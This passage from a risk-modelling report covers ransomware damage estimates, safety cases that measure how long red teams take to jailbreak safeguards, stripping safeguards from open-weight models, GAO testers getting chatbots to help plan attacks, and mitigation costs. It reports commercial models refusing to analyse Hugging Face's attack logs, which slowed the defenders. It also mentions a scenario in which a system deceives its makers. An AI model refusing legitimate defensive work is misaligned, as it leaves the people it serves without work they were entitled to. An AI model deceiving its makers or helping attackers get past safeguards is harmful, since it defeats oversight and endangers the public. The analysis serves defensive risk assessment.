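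Early counts also change. KB Kookmin Bank first reported 119 affected customers and later 2,210, according to The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that only 99 of the original 119 were customers, and that the other 20 were current or former employees. News coverage also adds errors. Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* misreports the 400 targets Straiker identified as 400 institutions from which the group had stolen passwords and details.

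The most serious gap for a risk model is that hardly anyone counts failed attempts. Suppose insurers record 90 successful ransomware attacks in a year, up from 50, as in the first version of the running example. Their figure would be the same whether criminals made 1,800 attempts at the old success rate of 5% or the old 1,000 attempts at a new rate of 9%. The best response may be to restrict criminals' access to AI if the number of attempts has grown, but firms may need better defences if a larger share of attempts now succeeds.

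### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* included enough dated predictions for people to start grading it after a year. AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised to "more like 75%". If the pace stays constant, an event that the scenario places 30 months after publication would come after about 46 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 40 months at 75%.

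The overall grade combines measures with very different scores. One of the authors explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that a score of 80% was the average of company valuations and revenue, and that revenue was higher than the scenario had projected. The measure of how much AI speeds up AI research scored only 17%, mostly because the authors had revised their view of how large the initial effect was. The AI Futures Project concedes that its estimate for early 2025 was too high and says it wishes it had better estimates. Different measures or weights could have produced a noticeably different grade from the same facts.

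That weak measurement matters because the later part of *AI 2027* depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI systems take over more and more of this research, progress accelerates sharply, and a system that has learned to deceive its makers gains influence. If the speedup is smaller than *AI 2027* assumes, the delay will grow with time, and the 40 months will be too short. If the speedup comes late but is strong, progress could catch up with the scenario.

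Grading the scenario's predictions for 2025 cannot show whether a later system will deceive anyone or whether governments will respond. Progress on benchmarks can still raise the probability of the whole scenario by making its early steps more certain. Similarly, Carlsmith's estimate nearly doubles once its first two steps have come true, even if nobody has learned anything about the other four.

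It would also be wrong to treat each missed detail as a refutation. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even if each one is unlikely. Readers should judge the forecast mainly on its general pace and causal claims, since a decision would rest on those. A company name or a month matters much less.

### What forecasters tend to get wrong

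The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of specialists and superforecasters, found that experts had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Modellers have two reasons to hesitate before concluding from this that expert estimates of AI risk are also too low.

Forecasters do not always underestimate AI progress. An analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the forecasters it studied had predicted more progress for 2025 than occurred. Its author thought that forecasters as a whole should not change their views much as a result. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, so a group's record depends partly on who is in it.

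The other reason is that a benchmark score is several steps away from a harm. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core tasks. People can underestimate how fast scores will rise while overestimating what a given score enables a person to do. In a risk model, the first error lowers the estimated risk and the second raises it, and nobody can say in general which is larger.

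A modeller who asks experts for estimates should check each expert's record on the same type of question. Someone who has forecast benchmark scores well deserves more weight on next year's scores, but that record gives much less reason to trust their estimate of how many criminals will take up ransomware.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

Nuclear engineers have been able to compare a famous risk model with a real accident. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its summary compared the danger from a hundred reactors with that from meteorites, which made nuclear power look very safe.

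Critics attacked the figures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. In 1978 the group reported that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more, but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The data were sparse, the treatment of failures with a common cause was weak, and nobody knew how to predict what operators would do in an emergency. The group could not tell whether the overall estimate was too high or too low. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and stopped treating the overall estimate as reliable.

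On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but very little radioactivity reached the public.

The study had been right about the kind of accident to expect. Regulators had focused on large pipes suddenly breaking, but the study found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. It had also calculated that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

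The critics were right about the numbers. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years by then. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2.5%. One accident can't prove such an estimate wrong, but it is a reason to doubt the estimate's precision. The study had also examined only two plants, neither of the Three Mile Island design. And it mostly considered operators failing to do something necessary, while the operators at Three Mile Island did something that made the accident worse.

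In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. The reactor was at low power and they found the fault in about twenty minutes, so there was no damage. The operators in Pennsylvania never received this warning, much as the signs that one OpenAI team saw in May did not reach the people who needed them in July.

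Regulators responded to the accident by using risk models more, while relying less on a single estimate of total risk. In 1988 the commission asked the operators of every plant to look for weaknesses in their own designs. Its next major study, published in 1990, covered five plants and gave much more attention to uncertainty. The industry set up an institute to share operating experience. The commission also began to study near misses systematically, as Lewis's group had recommended. Its analysts take a real event, mark the failed parts in a model of the plant, and calculate the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core.

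Estimating how likely each near miss was to become a disaster lets analysts learn from years in which no disaster occurs. If ten near misses each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the expected number of disasters was 0.01, although none occurred. The calculation still depends on the model for the steps that did not happen, so it can't reveal an error in those steps. But it gives analysts many more events to learn from. In the ransomware example, insurers who looked only at the 90 firms that lost a week of business would miss the 210 that restored their data from backups.

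## Estimating what a mitigation does

Insurers who count the firms that restored their data from backups are measuring the effect of one defence. Proposing a mitigation means predicting such an effect, namely that a certain action will make a step in the scenario fail more often or do less harm. Nobody can check the prediction unless the proposal includes the step and the expected size of the effect.

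### What a proposal must state

"We need more oversight of AI" is too vague to meet this standard. Two people could agree with it while one wants a regulator to read each company's safety report once a year and the other wants an employee to approve every action an AI agent takes. The annual review would make no difference during a ransomware attack. Requiring approval for every action would stop attacks, but also a good deal of useful work.

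A proposal should state the seven items in the table, which uses the example of a plan to close the accounts of criminals who use an AI system to prepare ransomware attacks. As before, the figures are illustrative.

| What to state | Account bans against ransomware |
|---|---|
| The link it acts on | Attempts per group, which fall from 15 to 12 a year |
| The mechanism | A banned group loses time while it gets a new account |
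| Who carries it out | The AI provider |
| How soon | The system starts within three months and closes an account within a day of the first warning sign |
| How somebody checks compliance | Outside testers open accounts, imitate criminals and time how long the accounts last |
| How opponents will adapt | They open accounts under other names or move to another AI model |
| What risk remains | $93.6 million a year, if nobody moves to another model |

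How quickly a mitigation acts is easy to overlook. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, covertly asked four AI products for help in planning attacks. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. A suspension that late would not have hindered the planning, but it would still raise the company's count of closed accounts. The outside testers in the table would catch the delay because they measure time.

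### Where a mitigation enters the model

A mitigation reduces the expected damage in the ransomware model only if it lowers the number of groups, the attempts per group, the share of attempts that succeed, or the damage per success.

| Effect | Example | Factor it lowers | Does it also reduce harm from attacks without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer actors | Police arrest the members of a group | Groups | Yes |
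| Fewer attempts | The AI provider bans accounts | Attempts per group | No |
| Lower success | The AI model refuses to help with an attack | Share that succeed | No |
| Less damage | Firms keep backups that attackers can't reach | Damage per success | Yes |
| Faster detection | Somebody reads the alarm at night | Share that succeed, or damage per success | Yes |

The model has no factor for detection speed, so the modeller has to decide which factors faster detection changes. The attack fails if staff disconnect the intruders before they lock any data. If staff act halfway through, the attack succeeds but does less damage.

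Quick detection may also block only one route of attack. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes an exercise in which testers from the US government's cybersecurity agency attacked two organisations. Within 20 minutes, one organisation isolated all three computers the testers had first broken into, which forced them off their planned route. When the exercise resumed on the assumption that an attacker was already inside, the testers still found ways to privileged systems through weak identity and cloud settings. A modeller who assumed that the quick isolation had stopped the whole attack would have overestimated its benefit.

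In the running example, with AI assistance and no new measures, 130 groups make 15 attempts each per year, 3% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected damage is therefore $117 million a year. Here is what three measures would do, alone and in combination.

| Measure | What changes | Damage per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | 2.5% of attempts succeed | $97.5 million | $19.5 million |
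| Account bans | 12 attempts per group | $93.6 million | $23.4 million |
| Better backups | Damage per success falls 40%, to $1.2 million | $70.2 million | $46.8 million |
| Safeguards and bans | The first two changes | $78 million | $39 million |
| All three | All three changes | $46.8 million | $70.2 million |

The separate savings from safeguards and bans add up to $42.9 million, but together the two measures save only $39 million. Safeguards stop one in six attacks that would otherwise succeed. The bans leave fewer attempts for safeguards to stop, so safeguards save a sixth of $93.6 million instead of a sixth of $117 million. The $3.9 million difference is a sixth of what the bans already save. A company that estimates each measure's savings as if it were the only one, then adds them up, counts some prevented attacks twice.

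Backups save the most, partly because they also help against attacks that would have happened without AI. They cut the baseline from $40 million to $24 million, so $16 million of their saving is unrelated to AI. The other $30.8 million comes from reducing the damage that AI adds, from $77 million to $46.2 million. A regulator with a limit on added damage should count only the $30.8 million, but a firm can count both savings, because a week's closure does it the same harm whether or not the attack would have happened without AI. Even perfect safeguards or bans could save no more than $77 million, because criminals caused $40 million of damage before they had AI.

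### From red-team hours to expected harm

This report has not yet explained where a figure such as 2.5% would come from. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate the effect of safeguards by measuring how long it takes to get past them. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example is a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that safeguards keep the expected harm below a fixed threshold.

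A novice here means someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers block dangerous exchanges that it fails to refuse. The developer bans users who persist and checks identities so that they can't easily return. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards, and updates its defences every day. Determined people will still get through sometimes, but the safeguards slow them down, and most people will spend only a limited time on an attempt.

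The estimate takes six steps.

1. Specialists in the threat write a set of requests that represents the help a novice would need.
2. A red team, meaning people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, tries to get useful answers to them. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in how much time. An answer earns full marks only if it is as helpful as the unprotected assistant's would be.
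3. The developer does not ban the testers, since that would interrupt the experiment. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team finds out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks.
4. The developer combines the results into one estimate of E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.
5. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage from a success, and how long people are willing to persist. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with time, both without any assistant and with an unprotected one.
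6. The developer delays the second of these growth curves by the time lost to the safeguards, and calculates the expected harm.

Write a for the number of attempts per year, D for the damage per success, p(t) for the chance that an attempt lasting time t succeeds, and f(t) for the distribution of those times. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of every length. The developer calculates R once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the protected assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (In the paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant, the success curve is the one for the unprotected assistant. This is apparently a slip, because the uplift could then never be above zero.)

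To get the curve for the protected assistant, suppose a user of the unprotected one makes Q useful requests a week. Then r requests take r/Q weeks, and

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

In words, the user reaches the same chance of success, but later by E(r).

Ransomware groups can illustrate the arithmetic, although they are not novices. Suppose half of their attempts last two weeks and half last four, and getting past the safeguards takes half a week per attempt.

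| Length of attempt | Without AI | Unprotected AI | AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Four weeks | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Average chance of success | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |

With unprotected AI, the chance of success grows by one percentage point a week. A group that loses half a week to the safeguards loses half a percentage point, which gives the 2.5% in the running example. If the red team had needed a full week, the average would be 2%, the same as without AI. If it had needed longer, the formula would give an average below 2%. But in practice the criminals would stop using the assistant, so a developer should not claim a success rate below the baseline.

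The developer can use this calculation to decide before the test what result would be good enough. In this example, a delay of one week is enough, since a longer delay would gain nothing.

Many more people will look for jailbreaks after release, so Clymer and colleagues have the developer keep testing and correct any dangerous weakness within a month, restricting access if necessary. To check whether a month is quick enough, they simulate a jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk rises gradually because attackers still need time to finish their attempts, and in the worked example it crosses the threshold after three months. Clymer and colleagues concede that a month would be far too slow for a harm that attackers can carry out in a few days.

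### Which assumptions hold

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind the uplift calculation and write that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This is easy for some assumptions. For example, the model assumes that a novice benefits from only a fixed number of requests per day, and the developer can set that number high.

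The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is much harder to correct. In the ransomware example, AI also attracts new groups and lets each group attempt more attacks. If a modeller keeps the baseline's 1,000 attempts, the higher success rate with unprotected AI gives an uplift of only $20 million, when the true figure is $77 million. Using the 1,950 attempts that criminals make with AI gives $39 million, which is still too low because the formula applies the same number to the world without AI. The modeller would have to assume 3,850 attempts, about twice the real number, to reach $77 million. It would be better to estimate the number of attempts with and without AI separately, but red-team tests provide no evidence about how many people an assistant will attract.

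The simulation has a similar weakness: it assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. A widely shared jailbreak would probably attract some people who would not otherwise have tried, so the risk could cross the threshold in less than three months. The model also treats attempts as independent, although a group that succeeds may teach others.

The method also assumes that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, but someone who is refused may ask a different model. Counting requests made more sense in May 2025, when Clymer and colleagues wrote about an assistant that answers questions, than it does now that one instruction to an AI agent can start many hours of work. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the case is difficult to make where a few requests are enough for serious harm.

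The GAO's tests give some idea of how long real safeguards delay an attacker. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours. That is a short delay for an attacker prepared to spend weeks. But the GAO agreed with Anthropic that its trials were too few for statistical significance. The tests also don't show how much the answers would improve an attacker's chance of success, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience and, as IBTimes UK notes, did not compare the products with an ordinary internet search.

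OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the responses, this time on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more of them. This is weaker evidence than a new red-team test would be, because OpenAI ran the comparison itself and because a person who was refused would have reworded the request and tried again.

### Layers that share a weakness

The $39 million saving from safeguards and bans assumes that the bans remove a typical mixture of attempts. This may be wrong if the same classifier blocks suspicious requests and flags accounts for bans. The bans would then remove careless criminals whose requests the safeguards already block, and miss the careful ones who evade the classifier.

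If the bans removed every attempt that the safeguards would have defeated, the safeguards would add nothing, and the two measures together would save $23.4 million. If the safeguards defeated only attempts that the bans missed, the two measures together would save the full $42.9 million. As with the firm's message filter and login check, testing the two measures separately can't show which case is true. A developer needs a red team that tries to get past the safeguards without being banned. Clymer and colleagues partly meet this need, because their testers lose time whenever they do something that would have led to a ban.

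Better backups would help even if the classifier failed completely, so it can be worth adding a layer elsewhere, such as in the victim's own systems, before adding another filter to the AI model. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but explain how to include them. A measure that makes society more resilient lowers either the damage per successful attempt or the chance of success, and the developer can change those figures in the same formula.

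Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead analysed the more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, a model they ran on their own computers. If such refusals slowed recovery enough to raise the average damage by 5%, safeguards in the ransomware example would save $14.6 million instead of $19.5 million.

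### Attackers the test leaves out

Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be more competent than the average novice, so that the test understates how well the safeguards work against novices. This is a sensible precaution, but the result still applies only to novices. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that Anthropic was unable to confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A state programme has specialists and far more than $30,000, so a safety case about lone novices is no evidence that safeguards would delay it.

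The same mistake could distort the ransomware estimate. Suppose skilled groups make a third of the attempts and succeed 5% of the time, while the others succeed 2% of the time. The average is still 3%, but the skilled groups cause $65 million of the $117 million in damage. If a test with unskilled attackers shows that safeguards prevent one success in six, and skilled groups get past them without losing any time, the safeguards save a sixth of the remaining $52 million, or about $8.7 million. A modeller who applied the test result to everyone would estimate $19.5 million, more than twice as much.

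Skilled attackers may also gain less from AI, since they can already do more themselves. A modeller therefore needs to estimate both how much the AI system helps each kind of attacker and how much of that help the safeguards remove.

### Closed and open-weight models

In October 2026 Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), a study of how a first major terrorist attack with AI might happen. It looks for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to the attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. In a Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper defines such an attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He expects it to involve either a closed model with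 poor safeguards or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The developer of a closed model controls all access to it, and Casper lists the measures this allows. The developer can keep hazardous research out of the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, which at the best laboratories involves over a million hours of computing to find and correct weaknesses. It can also monitor users' requests, the model's answers and the model's actions over long tasks, and watch for users who keep returning to dangerous subjects. Casper considers a model with all these measures very secure, though not perfectly, and says there is no known attack on the full combination. The GAO's results are a reason for caution about products on sale, but they don't refute him, because the four products may not have had the best version of every measure.

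*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) adds that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it. The developer can also ban users, which nobody can do when a model runs on the user's own computer. For example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

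Users can also remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. Casper estimates that modifying one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that Hadley directs, tested more than 130 models on requests that a terrorist might make. Open and closed models scored similarly before anyone modified them, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. But the score of one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 once someone had removed its safeguards.

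Evaluators may therefore learn very little about the version attackers will use by testing the released one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do with further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts safeguards into five stages: choice of training data, training, evaluation, deployment and later monitoring. The first three come before release, so a developer that publishes its weights must rely mainly on those.

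Everyone who attacks a closed model has to spend time on its safeguards, and the developer can increase that time by correcting weaknesses. With an open-weight model, one person can remove the safeguards and publish the result. In the terms of the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, E(r) for everybody else then falls to roughly the time it takes to download a file. The safety case also relies on the claim that no outsider is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, and that claim fails when a developer publishes the weights.

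All this concerns how easily people can get harmful answers, not how many attacks will follow. Tech Against Terrorism's score doesn't measure whether a person could act on an answer, and the organization found no evidence that terrorists or extremists use these models, apart from one extremist chatbot. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Casper sees credible risks within months or a year or two, but is less certain about biological and chemical attacks than about cyberattacks. Open models also have defensive uses, as Hugging Face's staff found.

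### When offenders switch models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that people blocked by one model's safeguards could "shop around" for another. CSIS likewise expects terrorists to rely on whatever tools are widely available. An estimate of what one provider's safeguards achieve should therefore include what users do after the provider bans or refuses them.

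In the ransomware example, safeguards and bans on one model save $39 million a year if all 130 groups keep using it. If half of the groups move to an equally capable model that has neither measure, the saving falls to $19.5 million, and if they all move, it falls to zero. If the alternative is less capable, part of the saving remains. The provider's statistics could look excellent in all these cases, because they no longer include the groups that have left.

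Casper says that open models stay about six months behind closed ones, and he expected an open model with the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol around Christmas 2026. If he is right, safeguards on the best closed model keep its newest abilities from most criminals for about half a year, which is useful if firms spend that time improving their backups. Better backups save another $31.2 million a year on top of safeguards and bans if no group switches models, and $46.8 million if every group switches to an equally capable model without safeguards or bans.

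Finding out whether criminals have switched requires counting the attacks made on their targets. A provider knows how many accounts it has closed, but only security firms, insurers and victims can tell whether the groups now make 12 attempts a year or still make 15.

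## Choosing between mitigations

Choosing between measures requires comparing their costs as well as their savings. In the ransomware example, suppose safeguards cost $5 million a year, account bans $4 million and better backups $30 million. These costs are illustrative, as are the savings estimated earlier, which assume yearly damage of $117 million.

| Measure | Cost | Saving | Saving per dollar | Net benefit | Net benefit if most offenders switch models |
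|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $5 million | $19.5 million | $3.90 | $14.5 million | −$1.1 million |
| Bans | $4 million | $23.4 million | $5.85 | $19.4 million | $0.7 million |
| Backups | $30 million | $46.8 million | $1.56 | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |

If nobody switches, backups save the most, while bans have the highest return per dollar and the highest net benefit. Which column matters depends on the buyer's budget. Somebody with only $10 million can't afford the backups and should compare returns per dollar. Somebody who can afford any one of the three should compare net benefits, because a tiny measure can have a very high return per dollar and still leave almost all the damage.

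A regulator who counts only the damage that AI adds would rank the measures differently again. Backups reduce that added damage by only $30.8 million, so their net benefit falls to $0.8 million, far behind the other two measures.

Who pays also matters. The AI provider would pay for safeguards and bans, and the firms would pay for backups. Because ransomware costs the provider very little, a provider that considers only its own finances might reject bans, even though they return almost six dollars to society for each dollar spent.

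### Choices that survive a wrong assumption

The last column assumes that safeguards and bans lose 80% of their effect because offenders switch to another AI model. Safeguards then cost more than they save, and bans barely cover their cost. Backups are unaffected because they work whichever model offenders use. Bans have a higher net benefit than backups only if they lose less than about 11% of their effect, so a buyer would have to be very confident that few offenders will switch to choose bans over backups.

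The case for backups depends on a different assumption, that they cut the damage from a successful attack by 40%. If they cut it by only 25%, they would save slightly less than they cost. So a buyer should test each measure by varying the assumption it depends on most, since varying only the offenders' behaviour will always make backups look better.

The buyer can also combine measures. These are the net benefits of four options, allowing for the overlap between measures:

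| Option | Nobody switches | Most offenders switch |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards and bans | $30.0 million | −$0.6 million |
| Backups alone | $16.8 million | $16.8 million |
| Bans and backups | $26.8 million | $15.6 million |
| All three | $31.2 million | $12.9 million |

Adding backups to safeguards and bans gains only $1.2 million if nobody switches, but $13.4 million if most offenders do, so backups work like insurance against being wrong about whether offenders will switch. Buying all three is best if nobody switches. If most offenders switch, it is $3.9 million worse than buying backups alone, but someone who bought only backups could miss out on $14.4 million if nobody switched.

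All three together have the highest expected net benefit if the chance of switching is below about 61%, so the buyer doesn't need to know whether it is 10% or 50%.

### Forecasts of biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that estimated the effect of a combination of measures. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI systems gained particular capabilities.

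The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test on which o3 did well. If AI instead enabled half of non-experts to synthesise a live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that make DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% should therefore be compared with 1.25%, not 1.5%.

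On these figures, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. But the experts also assumed that developers had to keep the weights of frontier models closed, so the forecast doesn't apply if capable open-weight models are available. The 0.4% is a forecast for all the measures together, so it can't show whether a government should begin with AI companies or with DNA suppliers.

There are good reasons to distrust the absolute numbers. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the institute found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast was right, the yearly risk should then have been around 1.5%. Yet in the later survey about the laboratory trial with novices, the median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different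 forecasters, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that AI matching the virologists raised people's risk estimates less than the first group had expected.

The middle half of the forecasts in that later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Knowing the subject did not guarantee accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that virologists expected 40% of novices with AI to complete the core laboratory tasks and superforecasters expected 16%, but only 5.2% did. The institute warns that the groups were small. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak and nine raised it.

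Even rough forecasts like these can support some decisions. Cutting the yearly chance of at least 100,000 deaths from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent roughly 850 deaths a year on average. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the measures would be worth about $8.5 billion a year. If the forecasts were ten times too high, the measures would still be worth $850 million a year. A screening programme that achieved most of this for $100 million would be worth buying in either case, but the decision to buy one for $2 billion would depend on whether the forecasts were right.

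### How much to spend in total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same value of life to ask what share of its income a society should spend on preventing extinction by AI. In the model, a representative person divides income between consumption and reducing a risk that materialises once, at the end of a period of about ten years. Spending more means consuming less now, but it raises the chance of being alive afterwards. The best share of income, s, satisfies

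s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million, divided by average US consumption of about $56,000 a year, gives V ≈ 180. For the other two, Jones takes what seem to be cautious values, an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

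0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Society should spend about 1.8% of its income on mitigation, even if people care only about their own lives.

The full model gives a much larger answer. Its baseline assumes that half of the 1% risk can never be removed, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or more than $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The main reason for the jump from 1.8% is that η comes out at 0.275 instead of 0.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

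| Assumption | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count too, in a number equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations the best amount was zero. The rule for spending nothing is roughly

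(share of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates) × (years) × (value of removing the risk, in years of GDP) < 1

In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the product would be 0.6, and the best choice would be to spend nothing. Lowering this one guess by a factor of five therefore cuts the best level of spending from almost a sixth of the economy to zero.

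The result therefore depends mainly on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of spending. Estimates of the risk are open to all the objections to extinction probabilities, and estimates of effectiveness are at least as uncertain, because nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars removes. The value of a life also matters, but it has a much firmer basis. The model gives good reason to think that a 1% risk would justify large sums if somebody could name projects that reduce it. It doesn't identify those projects, and it can't be used to compare spending on safety with slowing AI down, because it takes the development of AI as given.

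### Restricting access or building resilience

Safeguards and bans restrict access to a capability, while backups make its misuse less damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that governments should generally prefer measures that limit the damage. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They think restrictions on who may have powerful models would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failure would then affect everyone. They also note that a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a criminal's, so an email filter may be a better place for the defence.

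Critics doubt there will be that much time. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, replies that people are already adopting AI quickly and that it could far surpass human abilities before institutions adjust. If so, a defence that takes ten years to build would come too late.

The ransomware figures favour resilience when offenders can switch models. A firm's backups would also help if a runaway AI agent, rather than a criminal, had locked its data. Breakthrough Journal's essay argues that the focus on autonomous AI has diverted time and attention from the more obvious risks of people misusing these tools.

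But resilience works best when the harm can be reversed, as when a firm restores its data, and it can't undo deaths in an epidemic. Jackson and colleagues trace one strand of thinking about AI risk to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some dangers as intolerable instead of managing them. The case for prohibition is strongest when the harm is irreversible and a few suppliers control something the attacker needs.

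Companies outside the AI industry can also restrict access to what an attacker needs. If DNA suppliers screen their orders, they can still stop someone who uses an open-weight model, provided that suppliers in other countries screen theirs too. A government that restricts access to the newest AI models mostly postpones the harm unless it uses the extra time to strengthen defences.

### Three proposals of September 2026

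In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the development of frontier AI and embedding outside evaluators in the companies that build it, and the White House persuaded six companies to sign a voluntary accord. These three measures overlap, but they act on different steps in a risk scenario.

| | Slower development | Embedded evaluators | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link it acts on | The time between one capability and the next | What outsiders know about training, internal use and safeguards | The company's own controls and its response to failures |
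| How it would reduce harm | Developers and society prepare before the next system arrives | Somebody finds a problem earlier and makes the company act | Controls catch dangerous behaviour, and auditors check the controls |
| What makes a company comply | So far only its own decision; Amodei wants a law | Agreements with evaluators, and publicity | Reputation |

Amodei argued that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work with current models could greatly reduce the risk. The September essay proposed limiting the rate of progress but gave no number. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he published more detail on 30 November, including a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could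 help develop its successor.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* (2026) reports that Anthropic has itself adopted a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggested for a law. Anthropic is also delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security. It has found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

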